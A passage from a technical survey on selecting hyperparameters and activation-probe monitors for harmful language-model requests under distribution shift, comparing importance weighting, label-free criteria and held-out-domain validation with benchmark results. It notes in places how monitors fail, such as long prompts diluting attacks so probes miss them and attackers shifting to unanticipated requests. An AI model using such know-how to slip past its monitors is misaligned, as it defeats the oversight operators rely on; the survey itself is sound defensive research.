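Later tests of DEV were much less favourable. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) scored a million saved versions of image classifiers, trained with ten adaptation algorithms on 31 pairs of source and target. Plain source accuracy had the best average ranking performance for six of the ten algorithms and on two of the four dataset collections. *SKADA-Bench* (2024) measured the correlation between each score and target accuracy. It was at most 0.06 for DEV and 0.56 for simple importance weighting, compared with 0.98 for a score that used target labels.

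DEV's mistakes can also be very large. *Tune it the Right Way* (2021) reports occasional catastrophic failures, and suggests that DEV may need a careful choice of validation examples and source–target classifier. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025), when the shift was from photographs to clip art, DEV scored 49.3 and source validation 4.5, apparently in percentage points of regret. Both papers propose rival methods, but DEV's formula makes such failures unsurprising.

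The corrected score is the value, at a weight of 1, of a straight line fitted to the weighted losses. If the estimated weights are all close to 0.5, as they would be with no long prompts in the source, the line has to extend far beyond the data. With 1,000 validation prompts and weights that vary by about 0.01, probe A's score would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points around a value of 2%. The score could easily be negative, and an automated search would select a candidate with such a score. You et al. tried only a handful of values for each hyperparameter, so they were less likely to select a candidate because of an extreme score than a search over thousands of candidates would be.

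*A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation* (2023) notes that DEV can also collapse when the source error reaches zero. If a candidate makes no validation errors, every weighted loss is zero, whatever the weights. This could easily happen with activation probes, since some separate their validation data perfectly.

Musgrave and colleagues proposed a more stable version called DEVN. It divides the weights by their maximum, then shifts them so that they average 1, which makes the correction term zero if the same weights multiply the losses. The shift also brings the weights closer together. In the two-probe example, weights of 0.526 and 10 become about 0.95 and 1.9, as if only 9.5% of deployment prompts were long. DEVN therefore behaves more like source validation, which may be why it beat DEV on the datasets where source accuracy was a good guide.

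### Searching with several labelled sources

An operator may have labelled data from several places, such as expert-written attacks, synthetic conversations and past traffic. Nomura and Saito (2020), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization under Multi-Source Covariate Shift*, combine such sources in one score:

$$\hat e_T(h) = \sum_j \lambda_j \sum_{i=1}^{n_j} w_j(x_{ij})\,\ell\big(h(x_{ij}), y_{ij}\big), \qquad \sum_j \lambda_j n_j = 1.$$

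Source $j$ has $n_j$ examples, its own importance weights $w_j$ and a multiplier $\lambda_j$. Any fixed non-negative multipliers that satisfy the constraint give an unbiased estimate, so Nomura and Saito choose the ones with the lowest variance. Each source's multiplier is then inversely proportional to the variance of its weighted loss. In their small example, only one of the two sources resembles the target. Treating both equally gives a variance of 64.27, dropping the dissimilar source gives 4.27, and the best multipliers give about 4.2, so nearly all of the benefit comes from preventing the dissimilar source from dominating the estimate.

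A search method such as Bayesian optimisation can then use this score in place of the ordinary validation score. Nomura and Saito prove that the regret shrinks towards zero as the labelled data and the number of trials grow, if the search method has that property. The result assumes every source covers the whole target. A set of only short prompts or only long prompts would fail this condition for mixed traffic, but merging the two into one source would satisfy it.

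Nomura and Saito tested the method on two medical prediction tasks, treating one patient as the target and the others as sources. In predicting Parkinson's symptom scores, it had an average error of 0.40, compared with 1.10 for pooling the sources without weights and 0.07 for tuning on target labels. A simpler method, which looks for settings that do well on average across the sources, had an error of 0.42, a difference within the noise. On the other task, classifying blood cells, the gain over unweighted pooling was also within the noise. After choosing the settings, they trained the final models on labelled data from the target patient, so the results test only the choice of settings. An operator without target labels could not repeat that final training.

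### Which changes in a monitor's traffic qualify

Importance weighting is suited to cases where deployment has the same kinds of traffic as the validation set, but in different proportions. For example, coding requests may increase, or a new customer's users may write mostly in a language that the validation set already includes. If the operator knows which property has changed, simple counts can replace the classifier. In the two-probe example, the operator needs only the share of deployment prompts that are long, not their text, which helps where privacy rules restrict access to conversations. The long prompts in the validation set must still resemble those in deployment, and fifty short requests padded with public code may not be similar enough.

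The operator also has to check the effective sample size separately for harmful and harmless cases, because the false negative rate depends only on the harmful ones. Suppose the validation set has 100 harmful prompts with the same 5% share of long ones, but half of the harmful prompts in deployment are long. The effective sample size for the harmful prompts is then only about 19, and the five long ones carry half of the weight in the estimate.

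When harm is more or less common in deployment than in the labelled data, the weights should be based on the label, $p_T(y)/p_S(y)$. The cross-validation method of Sugiyama and colleagues also works with these weights. If half the validation set is harmful but only 1 in 100,000 deployment requests is, a harmful case gets a weight of 0.00002 and a harmless one a weight of about 2. The weights leave the false positive and false negative rates unchanged, but make each rate count towards the overall loss in proportion to how common harmless and harmful requests are in deployment. To calculate the weights, the operator has to know or estimate the prevalence of harm in deployment.

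A new kind of misuse violates the coverage condition. If the validation set has no examples of an attack, there is nothing to reweight, so the score will not reflect that attack however common it becomes. Attackers who adapt to a monitor can cause this deliberately by switching to requests that its developers did not anticipate.

A new definition of harm breaks the other condition, and this cannot be detected from the weights. If a company rewrites its policy but users send the same requests as before, every weight is 1 and the weighted score equals the old validation score, which was computed with the old labels. In the engine data of Lawal and colleagues, where a new kind of fault changed the correct answers in a similar way, the effective sample size rose from 344 to 367 rather than falling. After a policy change, the operator has to relabel the validation examples before weighting them.

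## Scoring candidates on unlabelled deployment data

Importance weighting needs labelled examples of every kind of traffic the monitor will process. An operator without them may still have plenty of unlabelled traffic on which to run every candidate. A label-free criterion ranks the candidates by properties of their predictions or internal features on that traffic, without checking whether the predictions are correct.

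No such criterion can work for every shift, because unlabelled prompts alone can't determine which of two candidates is right where they disagree, as shown by the earlier impossibility argument. Each criterion therefore needs an assumption about what correct predictions look like, and is only as reliable as that assumption.

### Confidence and balance

The simplest criterion is *prediction entropy*, which measures how unsure a candidate is. If a candidate gives target input $i$ the class probabilities $p_i$, its average entropy over $N$ inputs is

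$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k .$$

The operator selects the candidate with the lowest entropy, assuming that models are confident where they are right. But a model that puts every input in the same class with full confidence has an entropy of zero, the best possible value.

*Information maximisation* tries to exclude such models by adding the entropy of the average prediction $\bar p$:

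$$\mathrm{IM} = H(\bar p) - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H(p_i).$$

Higher values are better, and the first term is highest when the candidate predicts all classes equally often. The *nuclear norm* has a similar effect. It is the sum of the singular values of the prediction matrix, which has a row for each input and a column for each class. If a monitor is fully confident about every request, flags $n_1$ of them and passes $n_0$, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt{n_1}+\sqrt{n_0}$, which is highest for an even split. Both criteria therefore work best when the classes are about equally common in the target.

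A confidently wrong candidate can rank first on all three. Probes A and B from before have target errors of 21% and 6%. Suppose half of 1,000 deployment prompts are harmful. Probe A assigns each verdict a probability of 99%, and all its errors are misses, so it flags 29% of the prompts. Probe B assigns each verdict a probability of 90% and makes as many false alarms as misses, so it flags 50%.

| | Target error | Entropy (lower is better) | Information maximisation (higher is better) | Nuclear norm (higher is better) |
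|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 21% | 0.06 | 0.55 | 43.2 |
| Probe B | 6% | 0.33 | 0.37 | 40.2 |

Probe B's predictions are better balanced, but probe A's greater confidence outweighs this.

Confidence also depends on settings that have little to do with accuracy. Doubling all the weights of a logistic probe, including its offset, lowers the entropy but doesn't change the verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. Weaker regularisation usually produces larger weights. Judging from the formula, an operator who chose the regularisation strength by minimising entropy would tend to get the weakest one on the list, much as if they had minimised the training loss over weights and hyperparameters together.

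None of these scores changes if the two classes are swapped, so a monitor that reverses every verdict of a perfect monitor gets the same entropy, information-maximisation score and nuclear norm. Something close to this happened in practice when Kumar moved a deception probe to a new domain.

### Clusters, neighbourhoods and rank

A second group of criteria looks for structure in the target data. To compute the *V-measure*, the operator runs a clustering algorithm on the candidate's features for the target inputs, then compares the clusters with the candidate's predicted labels. With $\hat y$ for the predicted label and $k$ for the cluster,

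$$V = \frac{2hc}{h+c}, \qquad h = 1-\frac{H(\hat y \mid k)}{H(\hat y)}, \qquad c = 1-\frac{H(k \mid \hat y)}{H(k)} .$$

The homogeneity $h$ is 1 when each cluster contains only one predicted label, and the completeness $c$ is 1 when each predicted label falls in only one cluster. Adjusted mutual information also measures agreement between clusters and predicted labels, corrected for chance. All three measures assume that the real classes form separate clusters.

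*Tune it the Right Way* proposed *soft neighbourhood density*, a criterion that needs no clustering. For each target input, it computes the similarity to every other input, converts the similarities into probabilities with a softmax, and takes their entropy. A high value means the input has many close neighbours. The assumption is that a well-adapted model places examples of one class close together. But if a model maps every input to the same point, all the neighbours are equally close and the score reaches its maximum.

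*RankMe*, which was designed for models that learn without labels, estimates how many independent directions the features use, on the assumption that features using more directions transfer better. For an activation probe, the features come from the monitored language model, so every probe that reads the same layer with the same pooling gets the same score. RankMe could therefore help choose a layer, but it can't compare regularisation strengths or seeds. Other criteria measure the distance between source and target features, but a small distance does not guarantee a low target error, as in the earlier counterexample.

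### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate the target accuracy itself. The simplest estimate is the candidate's average confidence. This is correct if the candidate is *calibrated* on the target, meaning that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. In the example above, average confidence puts the accuracy of probe A at 99% and probe B at 90%, but the true figures are 79% and 94%.

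A more careful version uses labelled source data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the candidate's source error. The estimated target error is the share of target inputs below the same threshold. Doubling a probe's weights no longer changes the estimate, because the threshold changes with the scores. The method still assumes that confidence falls where errors increase. If both probes were as confident on long prompts as on short ones, their estimated target errors would equal their source errors of 3.9% and 4.2%, and the operator would choose probe A.

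Attention pooling could plausibly cause this failure. If a very long prompt dilutes an attack until it scores about the same as a harmless prompt, the probe misses the attack and its confidence doesn't drop.

Agreement between models provides another estimate. For two candidates with a yes-or-no verdict, the share of inputs on which they disagree is

$$d = e_T(h) + e_T(h') - 2\,P(\text{both wrong}).$$

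If the candidates never made the same mistake, $d$ would be the sum of their errors. This method can't detect shared mistakes. Even without any assumptions, though, their target errors can't differ by more than $d$. If two monitors disagree on 0.1% of traffic, choosing the worse one adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. In the two-probe example, the probes disagree on at least 15% of prompts, so the choice could matter a lot, but we can't tell from $d$ alone which probe is better.

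In *reverse validation*, the operator uses the candidate to label the target inputs, trains a new classifier on those predicted labels, and tests it on the labelled source data. The method assumes that wrong labels on the target would produce a classifier that does badly on the source. This may not hold for linear probes, because a new linear probe that reads the same activations may reproduce the candidate. Its source error is then about the same as the candidate's, and the method reduces to ordinary source validation.

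### The Ericsson benchmark

Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, tested 15 criteria with ten adaptation algorithms, mainly on image classifiers. In their main setting, six of the algorithms used both labelled source images and unlabelled target images. The tests covered 21 shifts, such as from photographs to clip art or from rendered objects to real ones.

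For each algorithm and shift, the researchers drew ten random combinations of hyperparameters and saved 20 versions of the model during each run, which made 200 candidates. They divided the target images into separate sets for adaptation, selection and testing. Earlier studies had often used the same images for more than one of these steps, and the best criteria did better on images not used for adaptation.

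The table shows the average target accuracy of the models that each criterion selected, and the rank correlation between the criterion's scores and target accuracy. It omits five of the 15 criteria.

| Criterion | Target accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle selection | 69.9% | – |
| V-measure | 66.3% | 0.65 |
| Adjusted mutual information | 66.3% | 0.62 |
| Source accuracy | 65.6% | 0.50 |
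| Information maximisation | 64.5% | 0.36 |
| Nuclear norm | 64.3% | 0.35 |
| Prediction entropy | 62.1% | 0.30 |
| RankMe | 60.9% | 0.29 |
| Distance between mean features | 51.6% | 0.30 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 34.5% | −0.15 |
| Calinski–Harabasz index (separation of clusters) | 25.9% | −0.60 |

V-measure had an average regret of 3.6 points, compared with 4.3 for plain source accuracy. Even this small improvement is uncertain, because most criteria had several versions, computed on different data or different layers, and the results are for the version that did best on average. An operator without target labels would have to guess which version to use. V-measure beat source accuracy for four of the six algorithms, but was 3.6 points worse for one of the others.

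An unadapted model, chosen by source accuracy, averaged 63.5%, so operators who adapted their models and selected by entropy or RankMe would have done worse than if they had not adapted.

A high correlation did not guarantee a good choice either, because a criterion can rank most of the candidates well and still put a bad one first. The adjusted Rand index, another measure of agreement with clusters, had the same correlation as adjusted mutual information, 0.62. With one algorithm, however, the models selected by the adjusted Rand index had an average accuracy of 46.5%, compared with 60.3% for those selected by adjusted mutual information.

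Activation probes are usually trained only on source data, so the most relevant result for monitors is for models trained the same way. Ericsson and colleagues trained such models with ten different learning rates and used the same criteria to choose among them. The best available models had an average target accuracy of 65.6%. Choosing by source accuracy gave 63.5% and RankMe gave 63.6%, but entropy gave 49.2% and soft neighbourhood density 32.5%. V-measure, which had the best average rank for adapted models, gave 48.0%, more than 15 points below source accuracy. The researchers had chosen the version of each criterion based on its results on adapted models, so other versions might have done better here.

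The best criterion also changed with the task. In a smaller test where models predicted the position of a digit in an image, a measure of the distance between source and target features gave the lowest average error. No criterion's correlation with target performance exceeded 0.17.

### Why the criteria did not fall back on the unadapted model

Ericsson and colleagues also tested two settings in which the algorithms had no source data. In source-free adaptation, an existing model adapts to a set of unlabelled target images. In test-time adaptation, the model adapts to each new batch of images as it arrives, and the researchers reset the model after every batch. They included the unadapted model among the candidates, so a criterion could always avoid a harmful adaptation by selecting the unadapted model.

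The criteria often failed to do so. The table gives each algorithm's target accuracy in percent. Office-Home contains images in four styles, and CIFAR10-C contains small photographs with added noise, blur and similar faults.

| Test | Unadapted | Selected by entropy | Selected by V-measure | Selected by RankMe | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-free, Office-Home, AAD | 56.5 | 4.8 | 60.2 | 61.6 | 65.7 |
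| Source-free, Office-Home, NRC | 56.5 | 40.7 | 62.7 | 57.3 | 64.9 |
| Source-free, Office-Home, SHOT | 56.5 | 59.5 | 61.0 | 59.2 | 64.0 |
| Test-time, CIFAR10-C, SHOT | 70.6 | 39.1 | 37.7 | 78.4 | 86.2 |
| Test-time, CIFAR10-C, TENT | 70.6 | 83.2 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.8 |
| Test-time, Office-Home, SHOT | 57.0 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 20.5 | 60.2 |
| Test-time, Office-Home, TENT | 57.0 | 2.4 | 55.9 | 42.6 | 57.2 |

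The last row shows how entropy can fail as a criterion. TENT adapts a model by lowering the entropy of its predictions, so its updates improve the criterion even when they make the model less accurate. The unadapted model is a safe candidate, but it will usually have higher entropy than a model that TENT has ruined, and including it doesn't help if the criterion ranks it below the ruined ones.

On the Office-Home test-time task, no criterion matched the unadapted model's accuracy with either algorithm. Even oracle selection beat the unadapted model by at most about 3 points, so there was little accuracy to gain. V-measure may have failed partly because a single batch contains too few images to form meaningful clusters.

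Operators who choose among probes trained only on source data avoid this problem, because no candidate was trained to optimise the criterion on target data. If they adapt their monitors to deployment traffic, they should not score them by a quantity that the adaptation improves.

### Benchmarks since 2024

Later benchmarks have not found a dependable label-free criterion. In *SKADA-Bench*, which covers several types of data, prediction entropy, soft neighbourhood density and Deep Embedded Validation each had a correlation of at most 0.06 with target accuracy. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert and Sójka, 2024) found that label-free selection worked reasonably well in most cases, but the only strategies that worked consistently used a few labelled target examples or the model's original training data.

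The largest recent test, *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026), applied 13 criteria to over 80,000 trained medical imaging models. The models had to recognise Alzheimer's disease, pneumonia or glaucoma after shifts between hospitals, patient groups or types of scan. Unlike most earlier benchmarks, the test used the criteria to choose between adaptation algorithms as well as between settings of the same algorithm.

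No criterion was reliable across all 11 shifts. Even when the researchers used target labels to pick the best criterion for each shift, the selected models fell short of oracle selection by 6.4 points on average and by up to 10.6 points. In one test with brain scans, the model selected by the best criterion reached 85.7%, while the best available model reached 93.2%. The best unadapted model reached 88.2%, although finding it would also have required target labels.

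The same group proposed a new criterion based on agreement. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, select a model in three steps:

1. Each of the 13 existing criteria nominates one candidate from each adaptation algorithm.
2. The average of the nominated candidates' predictions gives a reference label for every target input.
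3. The candidate that agrees most with these reference labels wins.

With two classes, the agreement score is

$$s(h) = \tfrac12\big[P(h=1 \mid r=1) + P(h=0 \mid r=0)\big],$$

where $r$ is the reference label. Across seven shifts, this method selected models with an average accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for the best single criterion and 90.8% for oracle selection. (Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies for the two classes.) The gap to the oracle therefore shrank by a little under a third.

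A much simpler version, which used the average prediction of all the candidates as the reference, reached 83.0%, so half of the improvement required no other criteria. Pooling the candidates from every algorithm before the nominations gave only 81.7%. The researchers suggest that each criterion may then nominate mostly models trained to optimise something similar to that criterion, which is the same problem as with entropy and TENT.

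Scoring candidates by agreement works only if the reference is mostly right. Suppose an operator has ten candidates, and eight use attention or mean pooling that misses attacks in long prompts. The reference will miss those attacks too, and the two candidates that catch them will lose points for disagreeing.

The source labels also remained useful in this second study, where the three best single criteria all used them. Two versions of You and colleagues' importance-weighting method scored 81.5% and 80.9%, and plain source validation scored 80.7%. Information maximisation scored 79.8%, and adjusted mutual information, which had done as well as V-measure in the Ericsson benchmark, scored 79.7%.

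### Predicting target loss for untried settings

The criteria so far score candidates that are already trained. *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues, 2026) proposes GOIMDA, a method that chooses which hyperparameters to try next. Like Bayesian optimisation, it fits a surrogate to the results of earlier trials. Its surrogate is a neural network that predicts the loss on an individual input $x$ for given hyperparameters $\lambda$, so it can predict losses on unlabelled target inputs.

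Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Train a model with one combination of hyperparameters and record its losses.
2. Fit the surrogate's weights $\theta$ to all the losses recorded so far.
3. Find the combination with the lowest predicted target loss, and write $G(\theta)$ for the target loss that this combination would really have.
4. Estimate how much a trial of each other combination would reduce $G$, and try the one with the largest estimated reduction.

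Retraining the surrogate for every possible result would take too much computation, so the fourth step uses an *influence function*, a first-order estimate of how one more data point would change a trained model:

$$\text{influence}(\lambda) \approx \nabla_\theta G(\theta)^\top\, H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb E\big[\ell(\theta; \lambda)\big].$$

The last factor measures how strongly the new result would pull on the surrogate's weights. The matrix $H_\theta$ is the curvature of the surrogate's training loss, and its inverse amplifies directions that earlier trials have barely constrained. The first factor measures how a change in the surrogate's weights would affect the loss of the recommended combination. The result of an untried combination and the true target loss are both unknown, so several additional networks, each trained on part of the results, estimate them.

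Yao and colleagues tested this kind of tuning on CIFAR-10. The labelled source had 500 images from each of three classes and 5,000 from each of the other seven. The target contained only the three rare classes, with 1,000 unlabelled images of each. GOIMDA found better settings for the target within a few trials and improved more consistently than several forms of Bayesian optimisation.

This evidence is limited because it comes from one dataset and three repetitions. The researchers attribute the baselines' weaker results partly to reliance on source performance, so the test doesn't show how much of GOIMDA's advantage comes from a better search and how much from a better criterion. They also did not compare GOIMDA with any of the label-free criteria above, or with importance weighting, which suits this shift if the operator knows the new class proportions.

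The method assumes that each input has the same distribution of labels in source and target. Its surrogate also has to learn from labelled source examples, so it can't predict failures that never occurred in them. For example, if a monitor's validation set contains only short prompts, the surrogate has no recorded losses from which to learn that some architectures fail on long ones.

### When almost all the traffic is harmless

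None of the benchmarks above tested a safety monitor on a language model, so applying their criteria to monitors is an extrapolation. The main difficulty is that several criteria assume roughly balanced classes, while harmful requests may be extremely rare.

Take a million requests, of which 10 are harmful, and four monitors that are fully confident in every verdict.

| Monitor | Requests flagged | Entropy | Information maximisation | Nuclear norm |
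|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000.0 |
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1,003.2 |
| Catches 9, with a false positive rate of 0.1% | 1,009 | 0 | 0.0080 | 1,031.3 |
| Flags half of all requests at random | 500,000 | 0 | 0.6931 | 1,414.2 |

Entropy gives all four monitors the same score. If the perfect monitor were even slightly unsure about a few requests, the monitor that never raises an alarm would score better than it. Information maximisation and the nuclear norm rank the random monitor first and the perfect one third, because they give higher scores to monitors that flag closer to half of the traffic.

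The medical results fit this explanation, although they can't confirm it. In three of the seven shifts that Xiong and colleagues used to test their agreement criterion, only 14–16% of the target cases were positive. Information maximisation did worse than source validation on all three, by 0.3 to 13 points. In the other four shifts, 41–73% of the target cases were positive, and information maximisation did better than source validation on three of those four. Harmful requests are usually far rarer than the positive cases in any of these datasets.

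V-measure has a different problem, which is that the clusters in a monitor's traffic may follow topic, language or format rather than harm. Suppose half of the requests are about coding, the activations form one cluster for coding and one for everything else, and harm is equally common in both. A monitor that flags every coding request gets a V-measure of 1, while a perfect monitor gets 0, as does one that flags nothing. V-measure could work if harmful requests formed their own cluster, but 10 harmful requests in a million are unlikely to when the clustering algorithm is set to find only a few large groups.

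The agreement criterion gives the two classes equal weight, so when harms are rare it can reward a candidate for repeating the reference's false alarms. If the reference flags 1,009 requests and only 9 are harmful, half of the score depends almost entirely on how many of the 1,000 false alarms the candidate repeats. A perfect monitor would score 50.4%, barely more than the 50% for one that never raises an alarm, and an exact copy of the reference would score 100%.

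Reverse validation would at least catch a monitor that never raises an alarm. The new classifier would be trained only on examples labelled "harmless", so it would label everything harmless and miss every harmful example in the source data. Ranking the remaining candidates would be much harder, because the new classifier would learn what harm looks like from at most about ten correct examples. With the third monitor in the table, it would learn from 9 correct examples and 1,000 false alarms.

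Even an exact estimate of accuracy would not show which monitor is better. The monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong about only 10 requests in a million, while the one that catches 9 of those 10 is wrong about 1,001. An operator has to know the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately.

When harmful requests are very rare, nearly every flagged request is a false alarm, so the share of unlabelled traffic that a candidate flags is a good estimate of its false positive rate. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, the estimate is too high by at most 0.001 percentage points, apart from sampling error. An operator could rank candidates by combining this estimate with the false negative rate on labelled attacks. The ranking is only as good as the collection of attacks, because unlabelled traffic provides almost no information about what a monitor misses.

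The long-prompt results of Kramár and colleagues show that scoring on unlabelled traffic can both help and mislead. Even a small sample of unlabelled long traffic would have ruled out the probe that took the maximum over tokens, because of its false alarms. But the plain attention probe would have looked like the best of the five on unlabelled traffic alone, even though it missed most of the long attacks.

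## Selecting for transfer before any deployment data exist

An operator who chooses a monitor before launch has no deployment traffic, not even unlabelled traffic. If the labelled data come from several collections, the operator can treat each collection as a domain, keep one out of training, and test candidates on it to see how well they do on a kind of data they have never seen.

### Leave-one-domain-out validation

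Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, set out the usual procedure. With $m$ source domains, the operator takes each combination of hyperparameters $\lambda$ and does the following:

1. Train a monitor on every domain except one, and measure its error on the domain left out.
2. Repeat this until every domain has been the one left out, which gives $m$ monitors with the same hyperparameters.
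3. Average the $m$ errors.

The operator then picks the combination with the lowest average and trains the final monitor on all $m$ domains. The score is

$$\text{score}(\lambda) = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m e_j\big(A(\mathcal D_{-j}, \lambda)\big),$$

where $A$ is the learning algorithm, $\mathcal D_{-j}$ the training data without domain $j$, and $e_j$ the error on domain $j$. The ordinary alternative is pooled validation, which sets aside some examples from every domain, so every kind of data in the validation set also occurs in training. Google's tuning of its Gemini probes went a little further than that, since Kramár and colleagues took harmless training traffic from one Google product and validation traffic from another.

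Leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that the source domains and the target are random draws from one population of domains. Under that assumption, the average error on held-out domains estimates the expected error on a new one. The estimate becomes unreliable if the target differs from the sources in a way that the sources don't differ from each other. For example, if every source contains only short prompts, the held-out error doesn't measure performance on long prompts.

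The sample size for this estimate is the number of domains, however many examples each contains. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a test of probes for malicious prompts that held out each of 29 datasets in turn. The standard deviation of accuracy across held-out datasets was 25 to 30 percentage points, so even the average over all 29 has a standard error of about 5 points. Comparing two candidates on the same datasets removes the variation they share, but an operator with three or four domains still has very little evidence about a new domain.

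### Average error or worst case

Suppose an operator has three probes and four domains, with these invented error rates on each domain when it is left out of training:

| | Chat logs | Coding requests | Translated prompts | Role-play | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe C | 2% | 3% | 3% | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Probe D | 9% | 10% | 9% | 12% | 10% | 12% |
| Probe E | 6% | 6% | 7% | 13% | 8% | 13% |

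Probe C has the lowest average and probe D has the lowest worst case. Choosing C has a regret of 8 points if deployment resembles role-play, and choosing D has a regret of 7 if it resembles the chat logs. Probe E is best on neither measure, but its regret is at most 4 points whichever of the four domains deployment resembles. An operator who mainly wants to limit regret can calculate each probe's regret in each domain and choose the probe with the smallest maximum.

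A worst-case score depends entirely on the domain where the monitor performs worst. If that domain is role-play and its examples are few or badly labelled, noise in those examples determines which settings are chosen.

A further problem for monitors is that some domains contain only one class. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained activation probes to detect malicious prompts and tested them by holding out each of 17 datasets in turn. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. The error on an all-malicious dataset is a false negative rate, and the error on an all-harmless one is a false positive rate. A plain average therefore weights false negatives and false positives by how many datasets of each kind the operator happened to collect. A worst-case score treats a 5% false negative rate as worse than a 4% false positive rate, although the false positives would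 usually be far more numerous in deployment. The operator can avoid both problems by averaging the two rates separately and combining them with weights chosen to reflect how serious each kind of error is.

### How well held-out domains have selected settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared selection rules on seven image datasets with nine training methods. For each method and target domain, they drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, and they repeated the whole study three times. The table shows average target accuracy, in percent, for four of the methods. CORAL and MMD push a model's features towards the same distribution in every domain, and IRM is designed to learn features for which the same linear classifier is best in every domain.

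| Training method | Pooled validation | Leave one domain out | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

IRM ranked eighth of the nine methods under pooled validation, sixth under leave-one-domain-out validation and second under oracle selection. Researchers who tuned on the target could therefore report that IRM beats ordinary training, when tuning on source data would have shown the opposite. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method for generalising to new domains is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its hyperparameters.

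Much of this contrast comes from one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the relation between an image and its label changes from domain to domain. Without it, IRM would rank last under oracle selection, and the deficit of leave-one-domain-out validation would shrink from 3.2 points to 0.8 for ordinary training. Some of the remaining deficit may arise because the scored models train on one domain fewer than the final model, so their best settings may differ from the final model's.

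*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) used a simpler design that keeps one fixed group of domains for validation. It compared hyperparameters tuned on those domains with hyperparameters tuned on more data from the training domains. Tuning on the held-out domains gave slightly better performance on the test domains for three of six datasets and the same performance, to the reported precision, for the other three. The largest gain was on Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset, where test accuracy rose from 65.8% to 70.3%. That gain could be partly luck, because the standard deviations over ten training runs were about 5 and 6 points.

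Camelyon17 also shows how a held-out domain can mislead. The training images came from three hospitals, the validation images from a fourth and the test images from a fifth. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth because its images looked the most distinctive, so the choice was not random.

| Training method | Accuracy at validation hospital | Accuracy at test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 86.2% | 59.5% |
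| IRM | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO (extra weight on the worst training domain) | 85.5% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 70.3% |

An operator who relied on the fourth hospital would have chosen either CORAL, with a regret of 11 points, or IRM, with a regret of 6 points. More images from that hospital would not have helped.

These results are from 2020, and pooled validation has remained common since. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, notes that most studies in that field still use it. The most careful recent comparison, Zaveri's *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026), gives little reason to switch. It first tested a score that gives equal weight to a candidate's average and worst accuracy on held-out domains. Compared with pooled validation under the same search method, this score lowered target accuracy by 0.12 percentage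 points on images in four styles and by 0.34 points on product reviews. Only the drop on reviews was clearly distinguishable from zero. The held-out score also needed three times as many training runs.

Zaveri then designed a better rule using two other image collections, looking at the target results while doing so. The rule keeps the best 16 of 64 combinations by pooled validation, then picks the one with the highest

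$$R = \bar a - \sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m (a_j-\bar a)^2},$$

where $a_j$ is the accuracy on held-out domain $j$ and $\bar a$ the average. Subtracting the standard deviation penalises candidates whose accuracy is uneven. (Among the three probes above, $R$ would select probe E.)

Zaveri fixed this rule before testing it on two new collections, photographs from wildlife cameras and images of car interiors. Over their 14 target domains, it beat pooled validation by an average of 0.10 points when both collections counted equally, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to +0.96. It did better on five domains, by up to 2.7 points, and worse on nine, by up to 4.3. The rule selected settings with higher values of $R$ in all 14 cases, but higher $R$ did not reliably mean higher target accuracy. The interval is too wide to show that the rule and pooled validation are equally good, and all the models were small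 classifiers with brief training. Still, two rules that sounded sensible produced no dependable gain, and an operator who invents a third would have to test it on domains that weren't used to design it.

### Held-out datasets for activation probes

The argument for held-out domains is stronger when pooled validation scores are nearly perfect for every candidate, as they often are for activation probes. Lower scores on held-out domains leave room for one candidate to do better than another. With Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. In *Latent Undertow*, the best probe architecture fell from 0.998 to an average of 0.918.

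However, no single setting was clearly best on the held-out data. Averaged over Fomin's datasets, layer 27 was 82.3% accurate and layer 31 was 81.8%. The gaps between settings were much larger on individual datasets. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, probes were 65% accurate when they read the final token before the model's reply and 43% accurate when they read the last token of the user's message. On LLMail, a set of prompt injections in emails, the order reversed, with 29% accuracy for the final token before the reply and 71% for the last token of the user's message. An average over such datasets therefore depends mainly on which ones the operator has collected. Fomin kept layer 31 and the last token of the user's message as defaults and used the held-out datasets to evaluate the probes, so the study doesn't show whether choosing settings by their held-out scores would have improved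 results on another dataset.

### HyperTime and validation sets ordered in time

Old traffic usually has dates, and an operator can treat each period as a domain. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HyperTime*, divide labelled data into $K$ consecutive periods, take one validation set from each, and calculate a combination's average loss $L_{\text{avg}}$ and worst loss $L_{\text{worst}}$ over the periods. The average has priority. The method first keeps every combination whose average is within a tolerance $\kappa$ of the best,

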